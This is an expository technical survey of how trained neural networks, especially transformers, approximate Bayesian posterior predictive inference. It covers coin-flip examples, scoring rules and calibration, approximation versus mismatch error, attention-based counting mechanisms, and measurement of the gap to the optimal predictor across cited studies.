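# Approximate inference in trained models and the sources of their systematic errors

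## What it means for a trained network to approximate Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference turns data into beliefs about something nobody can observe directly. It starts from a prior, which gives each possible state a probability before any data arrive, and uses Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities into a posterior. Statisticians usually do this by explicit calculation. Machine-learning researchers can approach it indirectly by training a neural network to predict sequences from many different sources, which pushes the network towards the predictions that the calculation would give. This is clearest in networks trained on artificial data from a known set of sources, and much less clear in large language models, which learn by predicting the next word across a vast range of text.

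No trained network matches the Bayesian answer exactly. People now use language models as advisors and forecasters, so it matters whether a model's stated 90% confidence is justified. When it is not, the problem may be in how well the network learned to infer or in its training data, and each needs a different fix.

### A coin as the worked example

Suppose a mint produces coins whose probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone picks a coin, flips it 32 times and sees 5 heads. The coin's bias is the task, the hidden process that generates one sequence of data. The mint's output is the training mixture, the distribution over tasks from which training sequences come, and it acts as the prior. The 32 flips are the context, the data a predictor has seen before it predicts.

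A coin that lands heads with probability θ produces any particular run of 5 heads and 27 tails with probability θ⁵(1−θ)²⁷. Multiplying this by the flat prior and rescaling the result to integrate to 1 gives the posterior distribution, Beta(6, 28). Its mean is 6/34, and 95% of its weight lies between about 0.07 and 0.32, so θ is still quite uncertain after 32 flips.

To predict the next flip, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all possible coins, weighting each by its posterior probability, rather than choosing one value of θ. The result is the posterior predictive distribution, which here gives heads a probability of 6/34, or 0.176. For this mint, the probability of heads on the next flip is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which is one half before any flip and two thirds after a single head. The raw frequency, 5/32 or 0.156, is slightly more extreme because it ignores the prior.

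Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) studied this case in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences from the uniform mixture, and the belief implicit in its predictions closely tracked Beta(6, 28).

### Why training on prediction leads to Bayes' rule

Nobody tells such a network about priors or posteriors. The explanation of why it behaves as if it had them takes only a few lines, and Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set it out in full. Training repeats one routine. The routine draws a task θ from the mixture, generates a sequence s from that task, and asks the network for the probability of each next symbol. It then charges the network the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that actually came. This charge is the log loss. If q(s)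 is the product of the network's stepwise probabilities, the charge for the whole sequence is −log q(s), and the average charge is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_s P(s | θ) · [−log q(s)] = −Σ_s P(s) log q(s), where P(s) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(s | θ).

The step from left to right works because the charge depends on the sequence and never on the task behind it, so the sum over tasks folds into the mixture P(s). The right-hand side exceeds its lowest possible value by Σ_s P(s) log[P(s)/q(s)], a quantity that is never negative and reaches zero only when q equals P. The best network therefore reproduces the mixture. And a distribution over whole sequences fixes the probability of each next symbol given the earlier ones, which for P is

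P(next | context) = Σ_θ P(θ | context) · P(next | θ, context).

That is the posterior predictive distribution.

Frequencies illustrate the same point. Among billions of training sequences, some open with the same 5 heads and 27 tails in the same order. These sequences come from coins of many biases, though coins with a heads probability near 0.16 contribute far more of them than coins near 0.6. Heads comes next in 17.6% of them, so a network without access to the coin's bias can do no better than to assign heads a probability of 0.176. Ortega and colleagues call such data Bayes-filtered because Bayes' rule already holds in the statistics of the samples, and the network only has to fit them.

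Any other prediction has a higher expected log loss. In this context the optimal predictor, which outputs the exact posterior predictive distribution for the training mixture, has an average loss of 0.672 bits on the next flip (a bit is the unit of log loss when the logarithm has base 2). Predicting the raw frequency of 0.156 adds about 0.002 bits, and predicting 0.05 adds 0.15 bits. This excess is the gap to the optimal predictor. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) proves that, averaged over the mixture, the excess log loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, from the exact posterior predictive distribution to the network's. The earlier *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) relies on the same identity to rank competing approximations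 correctly even when the exact answer can't be computed. This works because log loss on fresh sequences from the mixture differs from the divergence only by a constant.

The argument also holds for losses other than log loss. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) gives the version for squared error. Minimizing the average loss splits into a separate problem for each context, and the best single prediction in each context is the posterior mean. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the general theorem, which covers every strictly proper loss, a term explained below.

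The ideal case depends on four demanding conditions. Aswadi and colleagues list three: the network has enough capacity to represent the answer, the training data are unlimited, and the optimization finds the minimum. Ortega and colleagues concede that assuming the minimum is "a very strong assumption", and point out that in the worst case the number of distinct contexts a network must learn to handle grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. When the network is used, the test cases must also come from the same mixture as the training sequences.

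A small average gap also allows large errors on rare tasks. The loss weights each sequence by how often it occurs, so a task that makes up a thousandth of the mixture adds only a thousandth of a bit to the average loss even when the network's gap on it is a full bit. Training does little to correct such errors, so Ortega and colleagues expect a close match only for the most probable sequences.

### In-context learning and amortized inference

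Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In the coin example, the weights stay fixed once training ends, yet the network predicts very different things after 5 heads in 32 flips and after 27. Adapting to a new task from the context alone, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning. Wakayama and Suzuki describe its familiar form in language models, which can learn a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Training a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly is called meta-learning. Training changes the weights slowly, over millions of sequences, while in-context learning happens quickly, within a single context.

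Statisticians who focus on computation call this arrangement amortized inference: one network is trained to map any data set straight to an answer, instead of solving each inference afresh. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) contrasts it with "memoryless" algorithms, which do as much work to answer one question twice as to answer two different ones. In the paper's experiments on human reasoning, people answered a complex question faster if they had already answered a simpler question contained in it.

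Neural networks can make inference much faster. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, cite a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day. Conventional Bayesian methods estimate carbon dioxide by running a separate, computationally intensive optimization for each measurement, while a network needs its lengthy training only once. They report that trained networks typically speed up parameter estimation for statistical models at least a hundredfold.

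A trained network gains this speed by storing its prior in its weights, where the user cannot easily change it, whereas a statistician who calculates afresh can simply write down a different prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, applies this point to in-context learning, which it says can be very efficient on familiar families of tasks but inherits the assumptions of the training mixture. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) includes the same limit in its formal definition of an amortized approximator, which applies only with respect to a stated joint distribution of data and targets. The learner must answer for any data from that distribution with no further training, but the definition does not cover other data.

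### Scores, calibration and overconfidence

A scoring rule evaluates a stated probability by comparing it with what happened. The log score is the same as the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it stays dry. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The same forecast scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better under both rules. Some papers, including *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from classifiers, add up the squared differences for both possible outcomes. This doubles every Brier score for a yes-or-no question, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

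The Brier and log scores penalize confident errors differently. A forecaster who states 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98. At 99.9% the score is 0.998, only slightly worse, because it cannot exceed 1. The log score rises from 6.6 bits to 10 over the same change and has no upper limit. When rare, extreme outcomes are the concern, the choice between the two scores can determine which forecaster looks better.

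Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. Someone who believes 70% expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she reports 90%. If the score were instead the absolute difference between probability and outcome, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so a network trained on it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

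Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. They are overconfident when the probabilities are more extreme, or the stated ranges narrower, than outcomes justify. For example, a forecaster's 90% claims might come true 70% of the time, or its 90% ranges might contain the true value in only 60% of cases. A common summary is the calibration slope, usually defined as the factor that best fits the stated log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability for to the probability against) to the outcomes when the log-odds are multiplied by it. A slope of 1 is neutral, and a slope below 1 means overconfidence. At a slope of 0.5, a stated 90% should be 75%.

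A well-calibrated predictor can still predict poorly. For the mint above, a predictor that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half of all flips across all the coins land heads. Its log loss is one bit per flip, while someone who knew the bias of each coin would average 0.72 bits. *RCProb* gives the general warning that uninformative probabilities can have a small calibration error, and Hülskamp and colleagues note that a calibrated predictor can still be far from the posterior predictive distribution. A calibration check therefore cannot replace a measurement of the gap.

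### Approximation error and mismatch error

Even the optimal predictor makes some error because it sees only a limited context. A coin of bias 0.30 shows exactly 5 heads in 32 flips about 3% of the time, and the optimal predictor then predicts heads with probability 0.176. This is too low for that coin, but correct on average across all sequences that begin this way. Hülskamp and colleagues call this context error, and it falls as the context grows. Under squared loss, Wakayama and Suzuki isolate the same component as the posterior variance, which does not depend on the model.

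Approximation error is the difference between a trained model and the optimal predictor for its training mixture. Suppose a network trained on the uniform mint is given 5 heads in 32 flips and outputs 0.12 as the probability of heads on the next flip. The data were sufficient to infer the correct value, but the network's prediction is 0.056 too low, which adds about 0.02 bits to its expected loss on that flip. More training or a larger network might remove the error.

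Mismatch error is error that even the optimal predictor makes because the test case does not come from the training mixture. For example, a network that follows the (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) rule exactly will predict an 80% chance of heads after a fair coin lands heads three times in a row, when the true chance is 50%. Averaged over the possible outcomes of the first three flips, its log loss on the fourth is about 0.10 bits higher than if it always predicted 50%. More training on the same mixture would not help, because the network already matches the optimal predictor for that mixture. Reducing the error requires a mixture with more coins that are nearly fair.

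Both networks look overconfident, and an observer who sees only their stated probabilities and the outcomes cannot tell whether the cause is flawed inference or sound inference from the wrong prior.

Names for these errors vary across the literature. Hülskamp and colleagues, who study networks that learn to predict tabular data from synthetic examples, use "amortization error" for the whole distance between a trained network and the optimal predictor. They divide it into optimization error (training stopped short of the minimum), estimation error (the number of training sequences was finite) and "approximation error" in a narrower sense, the error that the best possible network of the given design would still have. The wide sense is the useful one for judging how far a given model is from the optimum. Their "prior error" corresponds to mismatch.

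Data can look unfamiliar to a network even when there is no mismatch. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) distinguishes a misspecified model, whose data follow a different distribution from the real data, from a simulation gap, in which the model may be correct but the finite set of simulated examples missed some cases. Suppose the mint does make coins of bias 0.99, but the training run happened to include almost none. The optimal predictor handles such a coin well, but the network may not, and its error is then approximation error rather than mismatch.

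The two errors can also occur together. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents software for amortized inference, compares trained networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that compute each posterior afresh by random sampling. Given data that their model does not fit, these algorithms still target that model's posterior. A trained network can deviate from that posterior towards something that reflects its training data and design, which adds a second error to the optimal predictor's.

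To separate them, we need the exact posterior predictive distribution for the training mixture. This is a one-line formula for the coin. Hülskamp and colleagues report that it is intractable for the synthetic data used to train current table-prediction networks, and nobody can even write down the mixture for a large language model.

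## How a network computes an approximate posterior

The optimal predictor for the mint needs only the number of heads and the number of tails in a run of flips. The likelihood θʰ(1−θ)ᵗ depends only on these counts, so every ordering of 5 heads and 27 tails gives the same posterior and the same forecast. The counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning that the full sequence provides no further information about the coin. There are more than four billion possible sequences of 32 flips but only 33 possible pairs of counts. A network that learns to count can therefore predict well despite the exponential growth in contexts that worried Ortega and colleagues.

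The prior determines how the optimal predictor converts counts into a forecast. After three heads and a tail, the optimal predictor for the uniform mint gives heads a probability of 4/6, or 0.667. Suppose a second mint makes only two kinds of coin, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers. After the same four flips, the coin is 16 times as likely to be the 0.8 kind as the 0.2 kind, and the forecast rises to 0.765.

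In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) argue that a transformer's attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence, selects and accumulates the sufficient statistics. In their account, the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, learn the map from these statistics to the forecast. They trained one small transformer on each of these two mints, and both models came close to the optimal predictor.

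### Counting with attention

A transformer represents each symbol in its context as a vector of numbers. An attention layer gives every available position a score, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by their total to get positive weights that add up to 1. It then returns the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. If 5 of 32 flips are heads and each position stores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, equal scores give an average of 5/32, which is the raw frequency of heads.

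Averaging discards the sample size. Five heads in 32 flips and 50 in 320 give the same average, although the longer run justifies a forecast closer to the raw frequency. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a marker at the start of every sequence can solve this, because its content never changes. Suppose that, before rescaling, each flip has a weight of 1 and the marker has a weight of 2, and that the marker stores the value ½. The output is then (5 + 2 × ½)/(32 + 2) = 6/34, the exact Bayesian forecast. With 320 flips, the marker's share of the attention falls from 2/34 to 2/322, so the prior has less influence on the forecast.

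In this design the whole prior is encoded in one learned number, the marker's score. For the uniform mint the score is ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives the marker a weight of 2. An error in the score would make the network seriously overconfident in short contexts but have almost no effect in long ones. If training left the weight at 1, the network would give heads a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.667 after a single head, and 0.167 instead of 0.176 after 5 heads in 32 flips.

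D'Angelo and colleagues worked with Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on the last few symbols. If only the last symbol matters, the sufficient statistic is a table of counts for every pair of consecutive symbols. Two attention layers can read off the row for the current symbol. The first copies into each position the symbol before it. The second compares the current symbol with these copies, gives high scores to the positions that match, and averages the symbols at those positions. If the current symbol is A, and earlier A's led to B three times and to C once, the output is three quarters B and one quarter C, not counting the start marker's contribution.

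Researchers call this circuit an induction head. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, observed it forming during training. Their networks first guessed uniformly, then used the frequencies of single symbols, and then switched rapidly to counts of pairs. A network stuck at the second stage may count accurately and still predict badly, because it counts single symbols instead of pairs.

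When the next symbol depends on two or more earlier ones, exact matches become rare. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that attention can then draw on partial matches, giving poorer matches less weight. They trained transformers on chains of five symbols in which the last two determined the probabilities for the next. With a start marker, the networks came close to the optimal predictor by adding a constant to the counts. Without one, they spread their attention over partial matches, which served as a rough substitute for the prior. The trained networks' attention patterns resembled those of a network whose weights the researchers had set by hand.

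Training can also produce networks that memorize chains instead of counting. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of chains with ten symbols each. When the set contained fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorized them. In the mature form of this circuit, the second attention layer averages information about all pairs of neighbouring symbols into one vector, which identifies the chain, and the last feed-forward layer retrieves that chain's probabilities. With more chains, the networks learned to count pairs, although the researchers estimate that with long enough training they would memorize sets of up to about 7,000 chains.

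For a finite set of chains, the memorizing strategy is optimal because identifying a known chain takes less data than estimating an unknown one. It fails on any chain outside the set, where counting still works. To test their account, Gibson and colleagues took the vector a network had computed to identify one chain and inserted it while the network was reading another. The network then predicted as if it were reading the first chain.

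A network can also accumulate evidence by addition, because the log-odds from independent pieces of evidence add up. In an experiment in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026), a cause with two possible values produces two effects, each of which matches the cause with probability p. If p is 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the value it matches, two effects that agree give 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out.

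The transformers in this study had only 4,051 parameters. After the attention step, one direction in their internal vectors tracked which way the evidence pointed, and a final rescaling step turned this into an approximate posterior. On combinations the researchers had withheld from training, the error was about ten times the overall average but still far below that of a random baseline, so the networks had learned a method that carried over to new cases.

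### Three operations and four architectures

Counts are enough when the hidden process stays fixed. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, propose that Bayesian prediction of sequences requires up to three operations, and built a task to test each.

- **Accumulating evidence** about something fixed. The network sees a new random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time, and must predict the partner of the next input. The exact answer is equal probability for every output that has not yet appeared.
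- **Carrying beliefs through a changing process.** Suppose someone holds one of two coins and swaps it with probability 10% before each flip. An observer who is 90% sure of the coin should be only 82% sure by the next flip, before seeing how it lands. The test uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between five hidden states and emits a visible symbol from each.
- **Retrieving stored hypotheses by content.** The network reads 16 pairs of cues and targets, then sees one of the cues again and must give its target.

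Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, Mamba and plain feed-forward networks. The LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, and the newer Mamba both read a sequence in order and compress it into a memory of fixed size. The feed-forward network receives the whole context at once. For the first two tasks, the table gives the average difference, in bits, between the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the network's prediction and that of the exact answer.

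| Architecture | Accumulating: error in bits | Carrying forward: error in bits | Retrieving: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so a small error in entropy does not prove that a prediction is correct. The researchers therefore also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence for their transformers. It was about 0.001 bits on new inputs in the pairing task and smaller on the hidden-state task.

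The LSTM matched the other networks on the accumulation task, but did no better than the feed-forward network on the hidden-state task. Retrieval is hard for any network with a fixed-size memory, because it must store all 16 pairs before it is clear which one is needed. A transformer can use attention to look up the pair when it is needed. Mamba nearly solved the retrieval task, but needed two and a half times as much training as the transformer.

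The paper presents its scheme as a "Structural Theorem" about which architectures can perform which operations, but offers no proof. It later acknowledges that the results describe what each design achieved under standard training, "not absolute capability limits". The results also depend heavily on the set-up. A transformer of almost the same size, with settings chosen for the hidden-state task, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than that of the transformer in the table. Mamba's twofold lead in that column is therefore weak evidence that it is better suited to changing processes.

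### Correct order, wrong probabilities

A network can compute the right statistic and still convert it badly into a probability. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (Chaudhry and Gadkari, 2026) studies a case that separates these two steps. A two-layer transformer is given 32 labelled points from two classes, each point a list of 16 numbers, and must classify a new point. The best rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new point under one class divided by its probability under the other. When the classes are equally common, the logarithm of this ratio is the log-odds that a predictor who knew both class distributions would give.

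In the variance task, both classes centre on zero but differ in spread, so the squared length of a new point determines the best guess of its class. The network classified 83.0% of points correctly, against 84.0% for an oracle given the true spreads. Its log-odds had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true log-likelihood ratio, so they ranked the cases almost perfectly. The linear correlation was only 0.60, so the relationship was not linear.

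Accuracy and rank correlation cannot detect this kind of distortion. If a network doubles the correct log-odds for every case, its classifications and its ranking of the cases stay the same, but it is overconfident, with a calibration slope of 0.5.

Chaudhry and Gadkari did not measure calibration, and the figure of 0.60 may exaggerate the problem. If the two spreads are 0.5 and 3, a typical point from the wider class has a log-likelihood ratio of about 250. Log-odds of 15 already give a probability very close to 1, and training does little to push them higher. Some of the curvature therefore probably comes from cases where correcting the log-odds would barely change the stated probability.

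In the shifted-mean task, the classes have the same spread but different centres, and the midpoint between them moves from one context to the next. The network scored 78.3% and the oracle 84.6%. Chaudhry and Gadkari call the difference an "optimality gap", but the oracle knows the true centres, while the network must estimate them from 32 noisy points. A rough calculation puts the best possible accuracy from those points at about 79%. Most of the gap is then what Hülskamp and colleagues call context error, which more training would not remove. The gap is smaller in the variance task because all 16 numbers in each point carry information about the spread, so 32 points are enough to estimate it closely.

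When the researchers tripled the typical size of the shift, the network's accuracy fell to 64.7%. The test cases no longer came from the training mixture, but the optimal predictor for that mixture would still score about 79% on them, because 32 labelled points locate the midpoint so well that the prior hardly matters. The loss is therefore almost entirely approximation error rather than mismatch error, and it occurs in a region that training rarely covered.

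### What depth adds

Chaudhry and Gadkari also checked how early the answer appeared inside the network. In the shifted-mean task, they could partly read it after an early layer, but in the variance task it appeared only at the final output. This evidence is correlational and comes from a small network, but it raises the question of when inference needs several layers.

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, answer the title's question precisely for one family of problems. The network must infer a hidden list of coefficients from noisy examples, and each layer can pool only a limited number of measurements across the context. A single layer has to choose all its measurements in advance, while a deep network can use early results to decide what to measure next. To make the comparison fair, they gave both kinds of network the same total number of measurements.

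Extra layers don't help if the prior is Gaussian. If a quantity has prior variance v and is measured with noise of variance τ², its posterior variance is vτ²/(v + τ²) regardless of the reading. The result of one measurement therefore never changes which measurement is most useful next, so a single layer can do as well as many. Trained networks with one layer and with several layers reached about the same error.

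The second prior was a branching tree in which each coefficient determines which of the others matter. An adaptive strategy for this prior measures the root coefficient, follows the branch that the result indicates and measures there. The deep network beat the best fixed plan that the researchers could find, while a one-layer network with feed-forward blocks only matched that plan. When the researchers replaced the deep network's choices of what to measure with choices it had made for a distant part of the tree, its error rose sharply, and it rose more the earlier they intervened. The deep network still did worse than the simple adaptive strategy, although its design allowed better inference than it learned in training. The researchers ruled out both the finite number of examples and too small a feed-forward block as the reason.

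### Whole predictive distributions and the limits of existence proofs

Depth has a different use in Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*. They study Gaussian process regression, which predicts the value of an unknown curve at a new point from noisy values at other points, under a prior that makes the curve's values at similar points similar. The exact predictive distribution is a bell curve with

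mean = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y and variance = c + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k.

Here y lists the observed values, G the similarities among the observed points, k their similarities to the new point, and c the new point's similarity to itself. The noise variance is σ², and I is the identity matrix. The inverse is the difficult part, and Richardson iteration, an old numerical method, avoids computing it directly. The method starts with a flat curve. In each round, it finds the remaining error at each observed point and corrects the curve everywhere by a similarity-weighted sum of those errors, with a small adjustment for noise. Attention is well suited to similarity-weighted sums, so each layer can perform one round for the mean and variance in parallel. A final feed-forward network turns the mean and variance into probabilities for a row of bins.

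Kang and colleagues prove that weights exist for which the total variation distance between the network's output and the exact distribution (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event) is at most a constant multiple of

e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε.

The first term is the error left after L layers. It shrinks exponentially as L grows, though slowly when ρ is close to 1. The second is the error of the final feed-forward network. The third comes from dividing the outcomes into C bins. The last is the probability that the outcome lies beyond the outermost bins, and neither more layers nor finer bins can reduce it.

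This result is compatible with Raj and Reddy's finding that depth does not help with a Gaussian prior, even though a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian prior, because the two problems are difficult for different reasons. Raj and Reddy's contexts contain so many examples, from such a simple distribution, that pooling them once gives a usable estimate, and the only limit is how many numbers the layers can exchange. In Kang and colleagues' problem, the matrix G changes with every context, so the network needs its layers to approximate a new inverse each time. They also show that the inversion becomes harder as the context grows. In a simplified version of their design, a depth proportional to the number of examples is enough to keep the error fixed.

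This theorem is constructive, meaning that it specifies the weights needed for the approximation. It therefore rules out one explanation for poor predictions, that a transformer of this design cannot represent the exact answer closely enough. It does not show that training would find those weights, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The bound is also an upper limit, so other weights could possibly do as well with fewer layers. When Kang and colleagues trained networks with the same overall structure but freely adjustable weights, the error fell with more layers and more bins, as the theorem suggests. However, a network that used another method of successive approximation might behave in the same way.

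Evidence about the method a network uses has to come from inside the trained network. D'Angelo and colleagues compared attention patterns, which gives stronger evidence than matching outputs alone. Experiments by Gibson and colleagues and by Raj and Reddy give stronger evidence still, because they altered a network's internal values and showed that its predictions depend on them. All of these networks were small and trained on artificial data. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that large language models contain similar structures, but describe this as an open question.

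## Measuring the gap to the optimal predictor

Researchers who design the training mixture can often compute the optimal predictor and measure, in bits, how far a trained network falls short of it. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a family of tasks, and a prior over them, for which the posterior predictive distribution is computable.
2. Train a network on sequences from this mixture, drawing a new task for every sequence.
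3. Freeze the weights, draw new test sequences from the same mixture, and record the probability that each predictor gives to every next symbol.
4. At each position, subtract the optimal predictor's log loss from the network's, and average the difference over the test sequences.

The comparison must use the same sequences for both predictors, because much of the variation in log loss comes from which sequences happen to be drawn. Any good predictor's loss is about one bit per flip on a nearly fair coin and far less on a heavily biased one. Subtracting one predictor's loss from the other's on each sequence cancels most of this noise.

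Write B for the optimal predictor, N for the network and x₁…xₜ for the context. The gap after t symbols, in the form that Feder and Urbanke use, is

Δ(t) = E[log₂ B(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) − log₂ N(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ)] = E[KL(B(· | x₁…xₜ) ‖ N(· | x₁…xₜ))].

The first expression averages the network's extra loss, in bits, on the symbol that occurred. The second averages the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two complete forecasts. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that the two expressions are equal when the test sequences come from the training mixture, so the gap averaged over that mixture is never negative.

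The second expression gives much more precise estimates. For a network trained on the uniform mint, Feder and Urbanke's subtraction gave a total of −0.0002 bits over 256 flips, with a standard error of 0.0014, so the estimate was too noisy to show any gap. The average divergence was 0.000012 bits per flip, with an error of about 3%.

The gap can vary greatly with position. When the counting network for the uniform mint has a start-marker weight of 1 instead of 2, the gap is zero before the first flip, because the network and the optimal predictor both give heads a probability of one half. The gap rises to 0.025 bits after one flip, then falls to 0.021 after two and 0.0009 after 32. The average over all 33 predictions is 0.005 bits, which hides the early peak.

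*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) splits the gap into the loss from information missing from the network's internal summary of the context and the loss from turning that summary into a poor forecast. Suppose two contexts are equally common, the exact forecast is 90% heads in one and 10% in the other, and the network's summary is the same for both. The best forecast from this summary is 50%, and its average loss is 0.53 bits higher than that of the exact forecast. If the network predicts 60% instead, the average loss rises by another 0.03 bits.

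### An early test with recurrent networks

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory of Ortega and colleagues on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten of them, an LSTM predicted the next observation in an episode of 20 steps. The data were coin flips, draws from three categories, or numbers from exponential and Gaussian distributions, and the hidden parameters changed with every episode. The researchers measured the gap to the optimal predictor as the KL divergence, summed over the 20 steps and averaged over 500 episodes.

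The other four tasks were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying each machine against using the better one. Mikulik and colleagues compared total rewards rather than action probabilities, because comparing probabilities would penalize differences between equally good strategies.

After training, the networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents on both kinds of task, and the ten training runs per task gave similar results. The networks learned different parts of an episode at different times, so a network whose training stops early may be close to optimal at some positions and far from it at others.

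Mikulik and colleagues also looked for the optimal predictor's sufficient statistics inside the networks. They could translate a network's internal state into the optimal agent's state with little error, but the reverse translation often failed. This is probably because the networks stored more than they needed, such as the order of the flips, and discarding the extra information would not have lowered the training loss.

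For comparison, the researchers trained networks that received only the last few observations. Short windows impaired performance badly. Lengthening the window to the whole episode restored nearly all of the lost performance on some tasks, but on others performance levelled off below the LSTM's.

### Transformers on structured sources

The tasks in that study were simple enough for a few running totals to suffice. Feder and Urbanke made inference harder by using Markov chains in which evidence about one symbol also bears on others. Apart from coins, they used five kinds of source:

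- **Pairs with a known code.** Each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of letters, and the two letters follow independent chains. A predictor that exploits this has to learn two 8-by-8 tables instead of one 64-by-64 table.
- **Pairs with a hidden code.** Sixteen symbols stand for pairs in the same way, but the code changes with every sequence. The optimal predictor sums over about 259 million possible codes.
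- **Uniform base.** Each of 64 symbols has its own probabilities for what follows it, and these share only a common degree of concentration.
- **Shared base.** The probabilities after every symbol are distorted copies of one unknown frequency distribution, so what follows one symbol is informative about what follows another.
- **Mixed families.** Each sequence comes from one of the three 64-symbol families above, without a label.

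The table shows the largest gap at any position the researchers tested. Where there are two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Source | Smaller network: largest gap in bits | Larger network: largest gap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, known code | 0.124 (2 layers) | 0.044 and 0.049 (4 layers) |
| Pairs, hidden code | 0.13 and 0.13 (2 layers) | 0.025 and 0.022 (8 layers) |
| Uniform base | 0.087 (2 layers) | 0.037 and 0.041 (4 layers) |
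| Shared base | 0.217 and 0.220 (2 layers) | 0.007 and 0.005 (8 layers) |
| Mixed families, first four symbols | 0.020 and 0.019 (2 layers) | 0.008 and 0.007 (4 layers) |

The hidden code shows most clearly what a small network misses. Here Feder and Urbanke report regret, the extra log loss relative to a predictor that knows the sequence's true parameters. The gap is the network's regret minus the optimal predictor's. After 1,024 symbols, the optimal predictor had a regret of 0.038 bits. The two-layer networks had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 bits, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pair structure. Both eight-layer networks had regrets of 0.040 bits.

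The eight-layer networks also had four times as much training, but this explains little of the improvement, because two-layer networks trained on the same number of sequences still had regrets of 0.128 and 0.120 bits. The effect of depth is harder to separate from that of width, because the eight-layer networks were also four times as wide. Feder and Urbanke suggest that a network needs some layers to count which symbols follow which, others to compare these counts and infer the code, and still others to make the forecast, but they did not look inside the networks to check.

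With the hidden code, the eight-layer networks' gap was largest after 256 symbols, at more than 0.02 bits, and fell to about 0.002 bits after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke's explanation is that the posterior is easy to imitate in short contexts, where it stays close to the prior, and in long ones, where it concentrates on one code. At intermediate lengths, many codes remain plausible and the correct forecast is sensitive to their weights.

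### Four predictions from the mixture alone

A predictor could have a small gap on ordinary test sequences and still behave quite differently from the optimal predictor elsewhere. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out what the optimal predictor would do in four further tests and checked whether the transformers did the same.

The first test used a mismatched source. The researchers took networks trained on pairs with a known code and scrambled the 64 labels, so that the code no longer separated the two letters. The optimal predictor for the training mixture has to go on treating the letters as independent, however long the context. Its regret therefore approaches

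R∞ = H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where H is entropy, U and V are the current letters as the old code reads them, and U′ and V′ are the next ones. This is the information that two separate chains cannot use. In the harder of two settings it comes to 2.237 bits per symbol, and the two-layer transformer's measured regret after 1,024 symbols was 2.309. The optimal predictor itself stood at 2.299, not yet at its limit, so only 0.010 bits of the transformer's loss separates it from the optimum. Almost all of the rest is mismatch error. The agreement was worse in short contexts, with a gap of 0.209 bits after 32 symbols.

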